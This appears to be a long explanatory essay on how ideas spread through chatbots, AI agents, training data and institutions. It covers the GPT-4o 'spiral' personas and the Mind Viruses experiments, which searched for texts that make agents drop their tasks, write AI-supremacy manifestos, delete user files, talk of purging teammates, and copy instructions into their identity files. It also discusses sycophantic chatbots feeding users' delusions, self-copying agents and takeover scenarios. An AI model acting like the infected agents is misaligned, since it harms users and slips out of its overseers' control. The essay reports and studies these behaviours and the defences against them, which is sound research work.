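OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the main model involved, from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, brought it back within days after users campaigned for it, and retired it in February 2026. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" noted that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return.

By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral. TechRepublic reports that posts fell sharply after the February retirement, but also that about half of her original accounts were still active in August. Either the remaining users are unusually loyal or the August article repeats an older count.

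One reader of Douglas's post considers the end of GPT-4o the clearest evidence against the parasite account. The reader argues that if the pattern could jump between models, it should have kept producing many new cases in Claude, Gemini and other models. The reader thinks training had just taught GPT-4o to talk in a vaguely spiritual way because this pleases some users.

The drop shows that the wave depended heavily on one model. It is weaker evidence about selection, because a real parasite would also decline if its most susceptible host disappeared. Selection among seeds could have been happening while GPT-4o was available and then stopped mattering. But many cases seem to have started without a seed, so the reader's explanation is probably closer to the truth.

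### Rival explanations

The reader's explanation is a version of the most common alternative, in which a flattering chatbot meets a vulnerable user and no idea has to be copied between people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes users whose delusions grew in their own chatbot conversations. One discussed physics until they believed they had invented a way to see the future, and another developed a new form of mysticism while writing stories about cosmology.

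This can happen even to users who aren't gullible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance they have made a great discovery, and expects a chatbot to agree with a true claim twice as often as with a false one. If they treat each reply as separate evidence, ten agreements in a row should raise their confidence to 91%. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its replies give no information about whether the discovery is real. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who update their beliefs perfectly and finds that some still spiral into false beliefs. This happens even when the chatbot is restricted to stating facts, or when users know it might be flattering them.

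Flattery also explains why Lopez found a few personas that opposed spiralism, since these seemed to mirror their users' views, but not why so many others settled on spirals.

Common training data might explain why the same ideas appear in so many conversations. Language models from different companies learn from much the same text, and everyone using GPT-4o was talking to the same model, so their similar conversations were not independent discoveries. Lopez noticed that some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, as one would expect if the model kept generating the same ideas. One reader of her report quoted a passage from 2023 in which Llama 2 suddenly began describing its own writing process in the first person, and listed recurring themes such as recursion, the void and strange loops. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that talk of resonance and convergence also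 appears in laboratory mind viruses.

Lopez later produced spiral-like behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, before her first known case. So a model can generate the themes without having trained on the 2025 posts. She had to induce the behaviour, though, and some of the themes may have come from her prompts.

A third explanation is that users were acting on their beliefs. In a comment on Lopez's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that people who think they have met a suffering, sentient being will naturally try to help it, and that calling these people hosts obscures this. The comment added that it would be odd to describe Christians as people infected by an unusual kind of text without mentioning that they believe it. Lopez replied that a happy, willing host can still have a parasite, and that the chatbots had also encouraged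 users' sense of their own importance.

This is a good objection to the word "parasite" but not to the idea of selection, since believing a text is a good reason to copy it. Beliefs about AI suffering may be what makes one seed spread better than another.

### Telling selection apart from the rest

Only the selection explanation claims that seeds changed over time because people recopied the more effective versions. To test this, researchers could collect dated seeds, work out which descended from which, as VanArsdale did with chain letters, and try them all on one fixed model. If the claim is right, later seeds should bring out a persona more often than their ancestors do, or make users more eager to repost them. As with the copied Facebook posts, a seed's popularity alone would not be enough evidence of selection.

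A second test would measure how much information a seed carries. One reader of Lopez's report compared the personas to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without passing on much information, because the potential to misfold was already there. To check this, researchers could start many conversations from several seeds and ask judges to match each persona to its seed. If the judges did no better than chance, the seeds would be triggers for something already in the model, and improvements to a seed would be unlikely to be inherited.

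*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), an essay on a personal website, proposes two experiments on training data. One is to ask models from before the 2025 wave neutral questions about the gap between chats and see whether they mention an "ache" unprompted. The other is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral posts from after April 2025 and one without. If both models produced the same vocabulary, the posts could not be its source. If only the first did, that would show that models can pick up the vocabulary from the posts in their training data.

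The role of flattery is easier to test. A company could randomly assign users to a more or less flattering version of the same model and count how many in each group developed such personas, with safeguards for anyone who became unwell. Researchers could also test the role of users' beliefs by telling some users that the chatbot has made the same revelations to thousands of other people, then seeing whether they still want to share its messages.

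Some of the material for the first two tests already exists. Lopez has been keeping an encrypted archive of the spores she finds and inviting users to send in their own.

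## Ideas that spread between AI agents

The spiral personas relied on people to paste text from one chatbot into another. AI agents can message each other directly and leave notes for themselves, so a text could pass through many of them without a person copying it. In August 2026, Vassilis Papadopoulos, McNair Shah, Sam Zimmerman and Jack Lindsey published *Mind Viruses*, which tested whether this can happen and what stops it.

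Earlier attacks spread text between models by exploiting the software around them, such as a shared memory that stores every message word for word. Papadopoulos and his co-authors instead wanted agents to pass on an idea because another agent had persuaded them to. The researchers call an agent *infected* once it has adopted the idea.

### A search for contagious text

It is hard to guess which wording will spread between agents, so the researchers used a search loop like the ones for ads. A language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote texts that each promoted one idea or action. A program kept the texts that spread best, and Kimi rewrote them. In one version, each generation had nine texts, and Kimi wrote three variants of each of the best three. A run usually lasted up to 14 generations, or about 130 texts. To get a top score, a text had to reach a second agent through the first.

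Searches for viral ads lack a good way to score candidates, but here the researchers could test each text on the same models it would later have to spread through. The scores were still noisy because each text got only a few trials.

### A coding team of six

In the first experiment, six agents shared a programming project. Five were ordinary coding agents, which took tasks from a list, edited shared files and kept private notes. The researchers gave the sixth a text from the search and allowed it only to send messages. After 30 turns, they told the other five that their memory was about to be wiped and gave them one last chance to write down what was important to them. Another model scored these notes from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its notes scored 3, meaning they clearly advocated the idea.

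Two of the ideas, whale welfare and AI welfare, were benign. The others were world dominance by one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over people. The benign ideas spread in nearly every model tested. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

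In one whale trial, the agents wrote code for interpreting whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, although they had no email. In an AI supremacy trial, Gemini agents stopped their assigned work, wrote manifestos and set up programs to keep the manifestos in place. An agent sent commands to the cloud service it ran on in only one trial in 20. Agents more often discussed isolating or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined, and this happened even between agents that had both started out uninfected.

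Most of this spread came from one agent broadcasting to the others. When the researchers let the sixth agent message only one teammate, who then had to persuade the rest, few of the others adopted the idea. An idea keeps spreading only if the agents who adopt it also persuade others.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment measured this directly. Two agents meet and exchange messages for ten turns each. If the second agent becomes infected, the researchers wipe its conversation before it meets a new agent, so it can pass the idea on only if it left itself a note.

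The best place for a note was the agent's identity file, which describes its character and goals. The software inserts this file into the agent's instructions every time it starts, and the agent can edit it. The researchers copied this arrangement from OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents.

If an infected agent converts a share *p* of the agents it meets, the idea spreads to a growing number of agents when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. The table shows the results of meetings involving texts that told agents to take an action.

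| Infected agent | Passed the text on | Failed to promote it | Other agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, text in its identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, text in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88% of the later agents had the text in their identity files, so the average *p* was about 50%. At that rate, the number of agents carrying the text would grow if each agent met more than about two others. Agents that kept it elsewhere mostly failed because they overlooked or ignored the note. A system that doesn't let agents rewrite their own instructions would therefore be much harder to infect.

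The actions ranged from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files and running a program from an unknown source. The search found texts for all four actions that spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth text, meant to make agents leak secrets, never spread on Haiku.

Beliefs changed more than actions as they spread. When the researchers moved the texts from the coding team into the chain, those promoting AI supremacy and German dominance failed at the first meeting, and the whale text lasted only a few meetings. The other three survived all ten meetings in a row, but by then the agents' answers to indirect questions showed little of the original belief. A new search that also scored those answers found some texts that kept their content. In others, the belief faded while the share of agents infected stayed just as high. By the late meetings,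 one text about American dominance had become a remark about depending on the Linux software that the agents ran on.

Agents retold the idea in their own words and blended it with the helpful character already in their identity files, so it drifted towards what models readily accept. This resembles Sperber's cultural attraction. Someone who started such a chain to spread a belief could end up spreading something else.

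Many of the winning texts avoided the drift by including an instruction to copy them word for word, which preserved both the content and whatever made the text spread. Kimi could read transcripts of earlier attempts in the chain, so it may have worked out this tactic from the failures rather than found it by chance.

### What made agents resist

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts in the chain. Even when the researchers put a text directly into its identity file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's general ability is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance.

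These comparisons are not quite fair, because the researchers tuned the action texts to Haiku and the harmful beliefs to Gemini 3 Flash. A text tuned to one model usually does worse on others, which makes the others look safer than they are. The researchers also work at or with Anthropic, which makes Claude. But they also ran the search against Sonnet 4.6 itself and found nothing that spread.

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and no harmful belief spread along a chain of Haiku agents. This protection depends on the agent recognising the harm. The text that made agents delete files worked because it presented the deletion as routine tidying.

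Idle agents with blank identity files were the easiest to infect. Coding tasks protected agents mainly by distracting them, since infected agents kept working and didn't pass the text on. Agents also became more suspicious when the researchers told them they were on a social network.

The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the identity file warning that mind viruses exist and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. The warning stopped the action texts completely, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text. The researchers then ran the search against Haiku agents that had the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had got past the first hop.

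The warning works so well because these texts need an obvious instruction in order to spread. Agents rarely follow an instruction that is too subtle, and even the best subtle text in this search infected the next agent only about 5% of the time. A cleverer attacker might still find a text that leads agents to share it without telling them to, or one that gets them to ignore their instructions.

The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. They take effort to make, often fail on other models and are easy to block. An attacker may not need one, because taking over a single agent often gives access to the computer the whole team uses. The risk would grow if companies gave sensitive work to agents that outsiders could reach only through several other agents. A widespread infection would be hard to remove, since any agent left infected could reinfect the rest.

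### Selection or a habit of the model?

In these searches, a program picked the winners. To see whether texts would also improve without a program choosing among them, the researchers ran the four action texts through 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each. All four survived. Most surviving copies of two texts were identical to the original, while the other two texts accumulated changes. The researchers then tested each surviving version in 50 new meetings, and some infected more agents than the original. Successful changes included gentler wording and a growing list of the agents that had passed the text on.

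This may be natural selection, but it could also be chance. In 50 meetings, a text that infects 55% of agents on average can easily infect 48% or 62%, so the best of several versions may have been lucky. Models might also soften the wording of any text they rewrite, whether or not this helps it spread. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a comparison in which models rewrite the text just as often, but versions are kept regardless of how well they spread.

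The researchers made a similar comparison for the odd language in many of the evolved texts, which mention resonance, consciousness and networks of "nodes". Kimi used much the same language in new texts that had not been through selection. Nodes came up in 86% of the new texts and 79% of the evolved ones. Most of the odd language therefore came from how Kimi usually writes. It may still help the beliefs spread a little, because removing it made the harmful ones spread less well on average.

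Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how much difference a comparison without selection can make. They gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. In one market, agents paid a fine for each wrong answer. In another, they paid for each *token* (word fragment) they wrote, but wrong answers cost nothing. When an agent went bankrupt, a model created its replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In a third condition, which had no selection, the researchers removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

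| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% with fines, but a fairer estimate of the fines' effect is the 27-point gap between that 94% and the 67% reached without selection. Accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, probably because the model tends to add detail when it rewrites instructions, and longer working gives better answers. With only ten runs, that rise could also be chance. The agents that faced fines also wrote more, but the difference from the condition without selection was too small to attribute to the fines.

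When agents paid for tokens, accuracy fell 27 points from where it started but ended 57 points below the control condition without selection, so the effect of selection looks larger when measured against the control. The market didn't reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less survived longer, and agents that write less make more mistakes. None of the agents knew the payment rules, so they couldn't have planned this. Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of problem, but anyone who studies how ideas change between agents has to separate the effects of selection from the changes models make themselves, because models rewrite texts in characteristic ways when they copy them.

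### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was the nearest thing to a test outside the laboratory. More than 150,000 agents joined within three days of its opening. Posts about AI consciousness, the lobster religion Crustafarianism and the end of humanity soon made headlines. Meta announced in March that it was buying the site, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

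It was often unclear whether a person or an agent was behind a post. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that these belonged to about 17,000 human accounts and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell the agents' own behaviour from human prompting by the timing of posts. Agents normally woke on a timer every four hours or more, so their posts should be evenly spaced unless a person stepped in. Li scored how uneven each agent's posting was by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Three gaps of four hours give a score of 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours give a score above 1.

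Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li counts the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as a sign of human influence, and the rest were unclear. An agent could also post irregularly because its computer was unreliable or because it responded more to some discussions than others.

Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown that reset every agent's login. Irregular agents made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the site came back, which Li attributes to regular agents having to wait for their owners to log them in again. But Li also found an unusually large share of regular agents over the first few days, and says this is because they didn't need their owners. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown supports the method less than Li suggests.

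None of the six most famous themes on Moltbook started with a clearly autonomous agent. This is limited evidence, because Li could classify the first poster by timing for only four of them, and four agents picked at random from all the classified agents would have about a 50% chance of including no autonomous ones.

Changes in the themes after the shutdown are somewhat better evidence. Hostile posts about humanity fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. This would be expected if people had been prompting them and didn't resume, but fads also fade on their own. References to "my human" fell from 17.2% to 4.4%. That phrase came from the site's instructions to agents, so thousands of agents could use it without copying each other.

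The instructions also seem to explain much of the other behavior on the site. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the amount of posting, commenting and spam shifted when the instructions changed. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests that these came from the underlying models. Many posts on Moltbook may therefore be similar because they had a common cause, rather than because the agents influenced each other.

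Some evidence suggests that agents influence each other within discussions. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that hostile early posts led to more conflict in later replies. Agents also posted more after getting many upvotes, and those later posts drifted away from their stated characters. Approval from other agents may therefore have affected what they wrote, much as engagement affects what people write.

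But long exchanges were rare, and 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post. Li estimates that features of a post lost half their strength within 0.58 levels of replies if a human-influenced agent started the discussion, and within 0.72 if an autonomous one did. At those rates, about 30% and 38% of that strength, respectively, would remain after one reply. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that either the site was largely a thin imitation of human conversation or any social behaviour among agents looks very different from ours.

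*Mind Viruses* also searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts for texts that spread themselves. Excluding one huge spam campaign, it found about 2,000 apparent attempts by some 400 accounts. The most prominent was an invitation to one of the site's forums, with a request that agents copy it into all their future posts. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, posted most of the copies on a regular schedule. A few other agents copied it, but the copying ended soon after the seven accounts stopped, so the invitation never spread more than one hop.

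Crustafarianism did slightly better, because other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down. It was also famous among people, who may have told their agents to join in.

A safer test on a private copy of Moltbook gave a similar result. The search found posts that infected one agent, but that agent's own posts were too diluted to infect the next. The only partial success used a program that overwrote an agent's identity file when the agent ran it. This method is closer to an ordinary computer virus.

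### The slower route through training data

Ideas can also pass between AI systems when one model's output becomes part of the text that later models learn from. Kulveit gives an example from May 2024, when Google's AI recommended putting glue in pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The idea came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it. AI systems then cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue.

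Kulveit says the article got into the training data, but a system that cites an article may have found it through a web search. Either way, the AI's mistake led a person to publish something that made the mistake easier to repeat.

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) works out what happens when this kind of loop runs many times. The theory uses *n-gram models*, which predict the next word from the few words before it by counting which words followed them in the training text. In each round, the model writes text that replaces some or all of the old text, and the next model learns from the result.

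Even if nobody prefers one text to another, rare words disappear by chance, a process called *drift*. If a word makes up a share *p* of the text and the model writes *M* new words, the chance that the word is missing from them is

(1 − *p*)^*M*

Riis demonstrates the process on Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, with batches of 120,000 words. A word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 30% chance of being missing from a batch, while one that occurs once in 10,000 is almost certain to appear. If the new text replaces all of the old, a missing word is lost permanently. Replacing only a tenth of the text makes the random changes in a word's share ten times smaller, and a word missing from the new text remains in the old. On average, a word's share doesn't rise or fall, so drift doesn't favour any particular idea, but it tends to remove unusual ones.

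Selection happens when people and programs choose what to publish. If they publish whatever is typical, the text gradually loses every pattern too long for the models' short memory, but rewarding correctness, quality or novelty can let longer patterns last. Later models learn word frequencies only from the published text, so they inherit the effects of those choices.

Riis's theory suggests why the glue recipe was unusual. An old joke that appeared once or twice would normally be lost among billions of other sentences. This one came back through human selection, because a journalist found the mistake worth writing about. The theory is about patterns of words, not beliefs, and Riis doesn't claim that modern language models work like n-gram models.

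Selection through training data also seems to have had little effect so far. The opinion piece *frontier labs need an antimemetics division* says that training models on each other's output has mostly spread habits of grammar and vocabulary, but predicts that this will change.

### When harm to people no longer slows an idea

Kulveit worries about what happens if AI systems become the main carriers of ideas. In the formula *R* = *b*/(*d* + *h*), harm slows an idea's spread only by removing carriers, as when the Xhosa stopped believing the cattle prophecy. An idea that spreads between AI agents could ruin people without losing any carriers. Kulveit compares this to a virus that lives mainly in one species and occasionally infects another. The virus doesn't depend on the second species to spread, so nothing keeps it from being deadly to that species.

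He expects successful ideas to persuade people to pour resources into the AI systems that spread them, which he considers more likely than mass self-destruction. His examples include the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors, and ideologies in which morality is supposedly solved and people are expected to make sacrifices for fairly random goals.

Several readers of his essay objected that this argument predicts indifference to people rather than hostility. One pointed out that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa people to spread them, yet those ideas haven't evolved to harm the Xhosa as much as possible. Another expected the fittest ideas among language models to be whatever those models tend to repeat, which might be very strange and have nothing to do with people.

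This seems right, though incomplete. As with Douglas's four routes, selection favours harm only if it helps the idea spread, and giving resources to AI systems is one of the few harmful features that plausibly would help. More computers running agents means more carriers, and at present people own the computers. As long as people have something the carriers need, selection could therefore favour ideas that influence people.

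The experiments also suggest that an idea's harm to people can slow its spread even when only AI agents carry it. Agents took up harmful ideas less readily because their developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. This training lowers *b* in the formula, much as people's vigilance does, and like vigilance it doesn't stop an idea whose harm is hard to recognise.

The other main reply is that people still control the hardware, the training and the money. Their control puts harm to people back into *h*, because an owner who suffers can wipe the agent. As an invented example, suppose an infected agent converts 0.6 other agents a day and loses the idea for ordinary reasons at a rate of 0.1 a day. If its owner never interferes, *R* is 6. If owners take ten days on average to notice the harm and wipe the agent, *R* is 3, and if they take one day, it is about 0.55 and the idea dies out.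 To stop the idea, owners have to notice the harm, trace it to the agent and act before the agent passes the idea on.

Some control of this kind already exists. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, a Meta executive said that buying Moltbook gave the company a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". A registry makes it easier to find whoever is responsible for an infected agent, but only if that agent is registered.

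*Personality self-replicators* (2026) considers agents that spread by copying themselves. An agent like those on OpenClaw consists of a few text files plus access to a language model, so it is much easier to copy than the model. The copies still run on somebody else's model, so a company that noticed them could cut off their access. According to the essay, though, they might be as hard to shut down as computer viruses.

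Tom Davidson, who also studies AI risk, made a broader version of this argument in response to an earlier paper Kulveit co-wrote. He argued that people will remain the main consumers of culture and will own great wealth, so an ideology that is openly bad for them should still lose. He accepted that such an ideology would no longer die out through the self-destruction of the groups producing it.

Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want, so control over money and machines doesn't help people who have come to want the wrong thing. Wealthy people can hold very odd beliefs, and he writes that the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle if they had held a vote.

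The disagreement depends largely on how well AI systems can permanently change people's minds. The evidence so far favours Davidson, since most of the effect of even very persuasive AI conversations fades within months. But that evidence comes from conversations about single political issues, which don't show what happens when someone hears the same idea every day from the systems they rely on for advice.

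The philosopher Maarten Boudry calls evolvable AI "domesticated, not feral" in the title of a 2026 article. The description is fair because people still build agents, pay for them and switch them off. But domestication doesn't guarantee the traits the breeder wants. In the simulated market, the researchers controlled the model, the problems and the payment rules, and charging for tokens still produced agents that got nine answers in ten wrong. They could have checked the arithmetic and changed the rule after a few rounds, but people whose agents give advice on politics or investments may have no correct answers to check it against.

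## How institutions can become carriers of viral ideas

Institutions, meaning organisations whose rules and jobs remain when their members change, also carry ideas. Companies, universities, churches and government agencies can preserve an idea long after everyone who introduced it has left. Many institutions now use AI to read and write, so AI could influence which ideas become rules.

### Why institutions are good carriers

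Someone who thinks every job interview should include a logic puzzle can recommend the practice to friends. If she runs a large company, she can also write the puzzle into the hiring manual, train every new manager to use it and send staff to conferences to promote the practice. The manual preserves the puzzle's exact wording, and the company pays for the promotion.

Training also protects an idea from staff turnover. Suppose everyone in a company follows a practice and a tenth of the staff leave each year. After 20 years, only about 12% of the original staff remain. But if training passes the practice on to 95% of recruits, about 96% of the staff still follow it. Hiring can raise that figure, because interviewers can choose people who already agree.

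Employees can follow a rule, and teach it to newcomers, without believing in it. In the formula *R* = *b*/(*d* + *h*), a person who loses faith in an idea and stops passing it on adds to *d*. An institution usually keeps carrying the idea until someone with authority repeals the rule, and that person may never have to deal with the rule's effects.

All of this helps useful ideas too. Hospitals would find it much harder to control infections if they had to persuade each new nurse that hand washing matters.

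### Practices that make an organisation look respectable

Practices that waste money may survive competition because organisations also need *legitimacy*, which means that investors, courts and employees accept them as properly run. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that a practice people regard as proper can bring an organisation money and protection whether or not it works.

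For example, a company may hire economists to produce forecasts that nobody reads or believes. The forecasts still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can show that they followed a sensible procedure. A company without the expected practices may look negligent, which can lead to higher insurance premiums or a lawsuit.

Powerful organisations also try to turn their own practices into rules for everyone. Carmakers lobby over the legal standards for cars, and their rivals then have to compete under them. An institution can therefore change the selection environment as well as respond to it.

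An organisation can succeed on appearances more easily when outsiders find its output hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, and a court can rule it defective, but it is much harder to show that a school failed to educate someone who has its diploma. Meyer and Rowan expected efficiency to decide success where output is easy to judge, and conformity to matter more in schools, research departments and government offices. Useless remedies similarly survive more easily than useless hunting methods, because it is harder to tell that they don't work.

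However, an institution can copy a policy word for word while its staff carry on as before, in which case the policy does little harm or good. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations often keep their formal rules separate from their daily work. For example, a no-smoking sign protects a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the ban.

Appearances also lead organisations to copy each other. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the sociologist Walter Powell used to see brightly dressed students hurry into the toilets before job interviews and come out in sober business clothes. He and Paul DiMaggio wanted to know what makes organisations grow alike too. Their 1983 article, reprinted as *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), describes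 three processes:

- *Coercive*: a government or funder requires a practice.
- *Mimetic*: an organisation that is unsure what to do copies others.
- *Normative*: people in the same profession learn the same methods and take them from employer to employer.

Mikaila Arthur, who studied the restructuring of American universities, argues that universities imitate each other in hiring consultants, who then spread particular practices among their clients. A consulting firm can therefore carry a phrase or a plan between organisations that have never dealt with each other, as a shared language model does for advertisers.

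In the 1990s, the management scholar Eric Abrahamson described some popular management techniques as *management fashions*. Consultants, business schools and the business press compete to supply managers with techniques that look rational and new, so a technique can lose its appeal just by becoming old. One of his cases was the quality circle, a small group of workers who meet to suggest improvements. Articles about quality circles multiplied in the early 1980s and then quickly became rare.

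Similarity between organisations is weak evidence that their practices are useless. The organisations may face the same problems, and copying the majority is often sensible for someone who can't tell what works, as in Henrich and Boyd's model of learners who misread one another. A rise and fall in the number of articles about a technique is also hard to interpret, because people stop writing about it once it becomes routine. To find out whether a practice is useful, researchers would need to compare organisations that adopted it with similar ones that didn't.

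### How rewards for publishing can spread poor methods

Scientific institutions that judge researchers by how much they publish may select for poor research methods without anyone intending it. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models how this could happen.

The model has 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which represents how careful its methods are. Careful work takes time, so the chance that a lab starts a study in a given round is

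1 − 0.2 log₁₀(*e*)

One in ten of the hypotheses that labs test is true. In the main version, every lab detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time, but the chance that it wrongly supports a false one depends on effort:

0.8/(1 + 0.2*e*)

Journals in the model publish new findings only if they are positive. The table applies these formulas to labs with three levels of effort.

| Effort | Studies per 100 rounds | Chance of supporting a false hypothesis | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are wrong |
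|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one, because it runs more studies and more of them come out positive. It even makes more true discoveries (8 per 100 rounds, compared with 5), since the model assumes that carelessness doesn't make true effects harder to detect. But it also publishes 60 wrong papers in the same 100 rounds, and readers can't tell them from the 8 correct ones.

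In each round, one of the older labs closes. The program then picks ten labs at random, and the one that has earned the most credit from its papers founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with small random changes. When Smaldino and McElreath started all the labs at an effort of 75 and let effort evolve, it collapsed and false findings came to dominate. Students learn from labs that do well, so this happens without anyone in the model cheating or working out which methods earn the most credit.

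Replication didn't prevent the collapse in effort. Smaldino and McElreath made conditions very favourable to replication, with a penalty worth 100 papers for any lab whose finding failed to replicate. When labs could evolve to do more replications, replications rose to only about 8% of studies. When the researchers fixed the share at 50%, effort declined more slowly but still fell to its minimum.

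Careless methods can spread even when there is enough replication for careful labs to do better on average, because only the most successful labs have successors. A few careless labs escape detection by luck and end up with the most credit of all. Suppose that five of the ten labs in a sample are careless and each has only a 20% chance of having escaped detection. There is still a 67% chance that at least one of them has, and the next lab inherits its methods.

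The real-world evidence for this process is indirect. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2005 had published an average of 12.5 papers by the time they were hired, and those hired in 2013 had published 22, so the pressure to publish has probably grown. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of *statistical power*, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Power to detect small effects in the social and behavioural sciences averaged 24% and showed no trend between 1960 and 2011, despite decades of advice to use larger samples.

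This shows that good advice was not enough to raise statistical power, but the model predicts that power would decline, and it stayed flat. Power may already have been near its minimum in 1960, or something else, such as the cost of recruiting participants, may have kept it low throughout.

The result also depends on whether effort improves a lab's choice of hypotheses as well as its testing. In *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020), it does both. A lab that makes the minimum effort picks a true hypothesis 1% of the time. A lab that makes ten times the minimum effort does so about 23% of the time, and no amount of effort raises this above 25%. A lab that makes less effort therefore tests more false hypotheses. As long as it still tests them fairly well, it rejects most of them and publishes less.

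Under these conditions, high standards can sustain themselves without any replication. But the bad outcome is also possible, and which one the labs reach depends on where they start. Giving every lab good hypotheses didn't help, because labs then gained nothing from being careful. Pressure to publish is therefore most dangerous in fields where thinking harder about a hypothesis does little to improve it.

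### The argument about AI

Smaldino and McElreath's labs changed because of how the system counted success. The argument about AI is that something similar could happen to many kinds of institution, and faster, if AI supplies the ideas and helps staff act on them. It has five premises:

1. Messages that AI has optimised reach people who make decisions in institutions. This is plausible. Managers and officials read posts, letters and ads like everyone else, but the experiments on AI persuasion mostly measured its effect on members of the public, and experts may be harder to persuade about their own subject.
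2. Staff use AI to draft documents, summarise evidence and help make decisions. This is partly measured. Drafting and summarising with AI are already common, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models tilt the posts they edit. It is plausible, but not established, that a similar tilt affects decisions.
3. Institutions that promote the most contagious idea gain support and money. This is plausible. In Caffier and colleagues' experiments, charity appeals by AI raised slightly more than appeals by people, although the sums were a few cents.
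4. Institutions spend some of what they gain on spreading the idea further. This is plausible and needs no AI, since churches already pay missionaries and political parties buy ads.
5. After enough rounds, spreading the idea displaces the institution's original purpose. This is conjectural. The model of science shows that rewards can have such an effect, but it contains no AI and no persuasive messages.

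The first four premises could describe a successful and honest charity, so most of the worry depends on the fifth.

Suppose a charity tutors children who struggle to read. It spends £1 million on fundraising in its first year, and always puts 40% of what it raises into the next year's fundraising. An accurate appeal, which says that tutoring helps children of any age, raises £2 for every £1 spent. Each £1 spent on fundraising then provides 80p for fundraising the next year, so the budget shrinks by a fifth each year, to about £330,000 after five years.

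The charity then uses AI to test thousands of versions. The most successful is the claim that children who can't read by the age of seven never catch up, which is false but brings in £3 for every £1 spent. The multiplier is now 1.2, and after five years the budget is about £2.5 million. The budget can't keep growing at this rate, because the charity will run out of new donors, but for a while the false claim raises enough money to pay for its own spread, unlike the accurate one.

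At first, the children gain too, because the other 60% of the money pays for tutoring. With the false claim, tutoring gets £1.8 million in the first year instead of £1.2 million. The harm starts when the staff act on the claim. They ask an AI assistant to draft a strategy from the charity's past documents, and the draft repeats the claim. Managers hire people who care most about the early years. The director persuades a minister to pay only for pupils under seven, so ten-year-olds lose tutors who were helping them.

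A study that compared tutored ten-year-olds with similar children without tutors would expose the mistake. But the charity would have to pay for research that might ruin its best appeal, and an outside researcher might not know there was anything to check.

### Larger movements with better tools

People who worry about this kind of shift disagree about what would drive it. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, speculated about *persuasion tools*, such as chatbots that argue for a chosen conclusion and programs that coach a person through a conversation. He expected ideological movements to use them to recruit outsiders and keep members loyal.

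Large movements would have an advantage in using AI persuasion tools, because they have more money and more recorded conversations to train the tools on, and the tools would improve with use. Kokotajlo thought this would probably lead to fewer, more powerful ideologies. These ideologies would also split less often, since everyone in a movement would hear the same centrally produced arguments.

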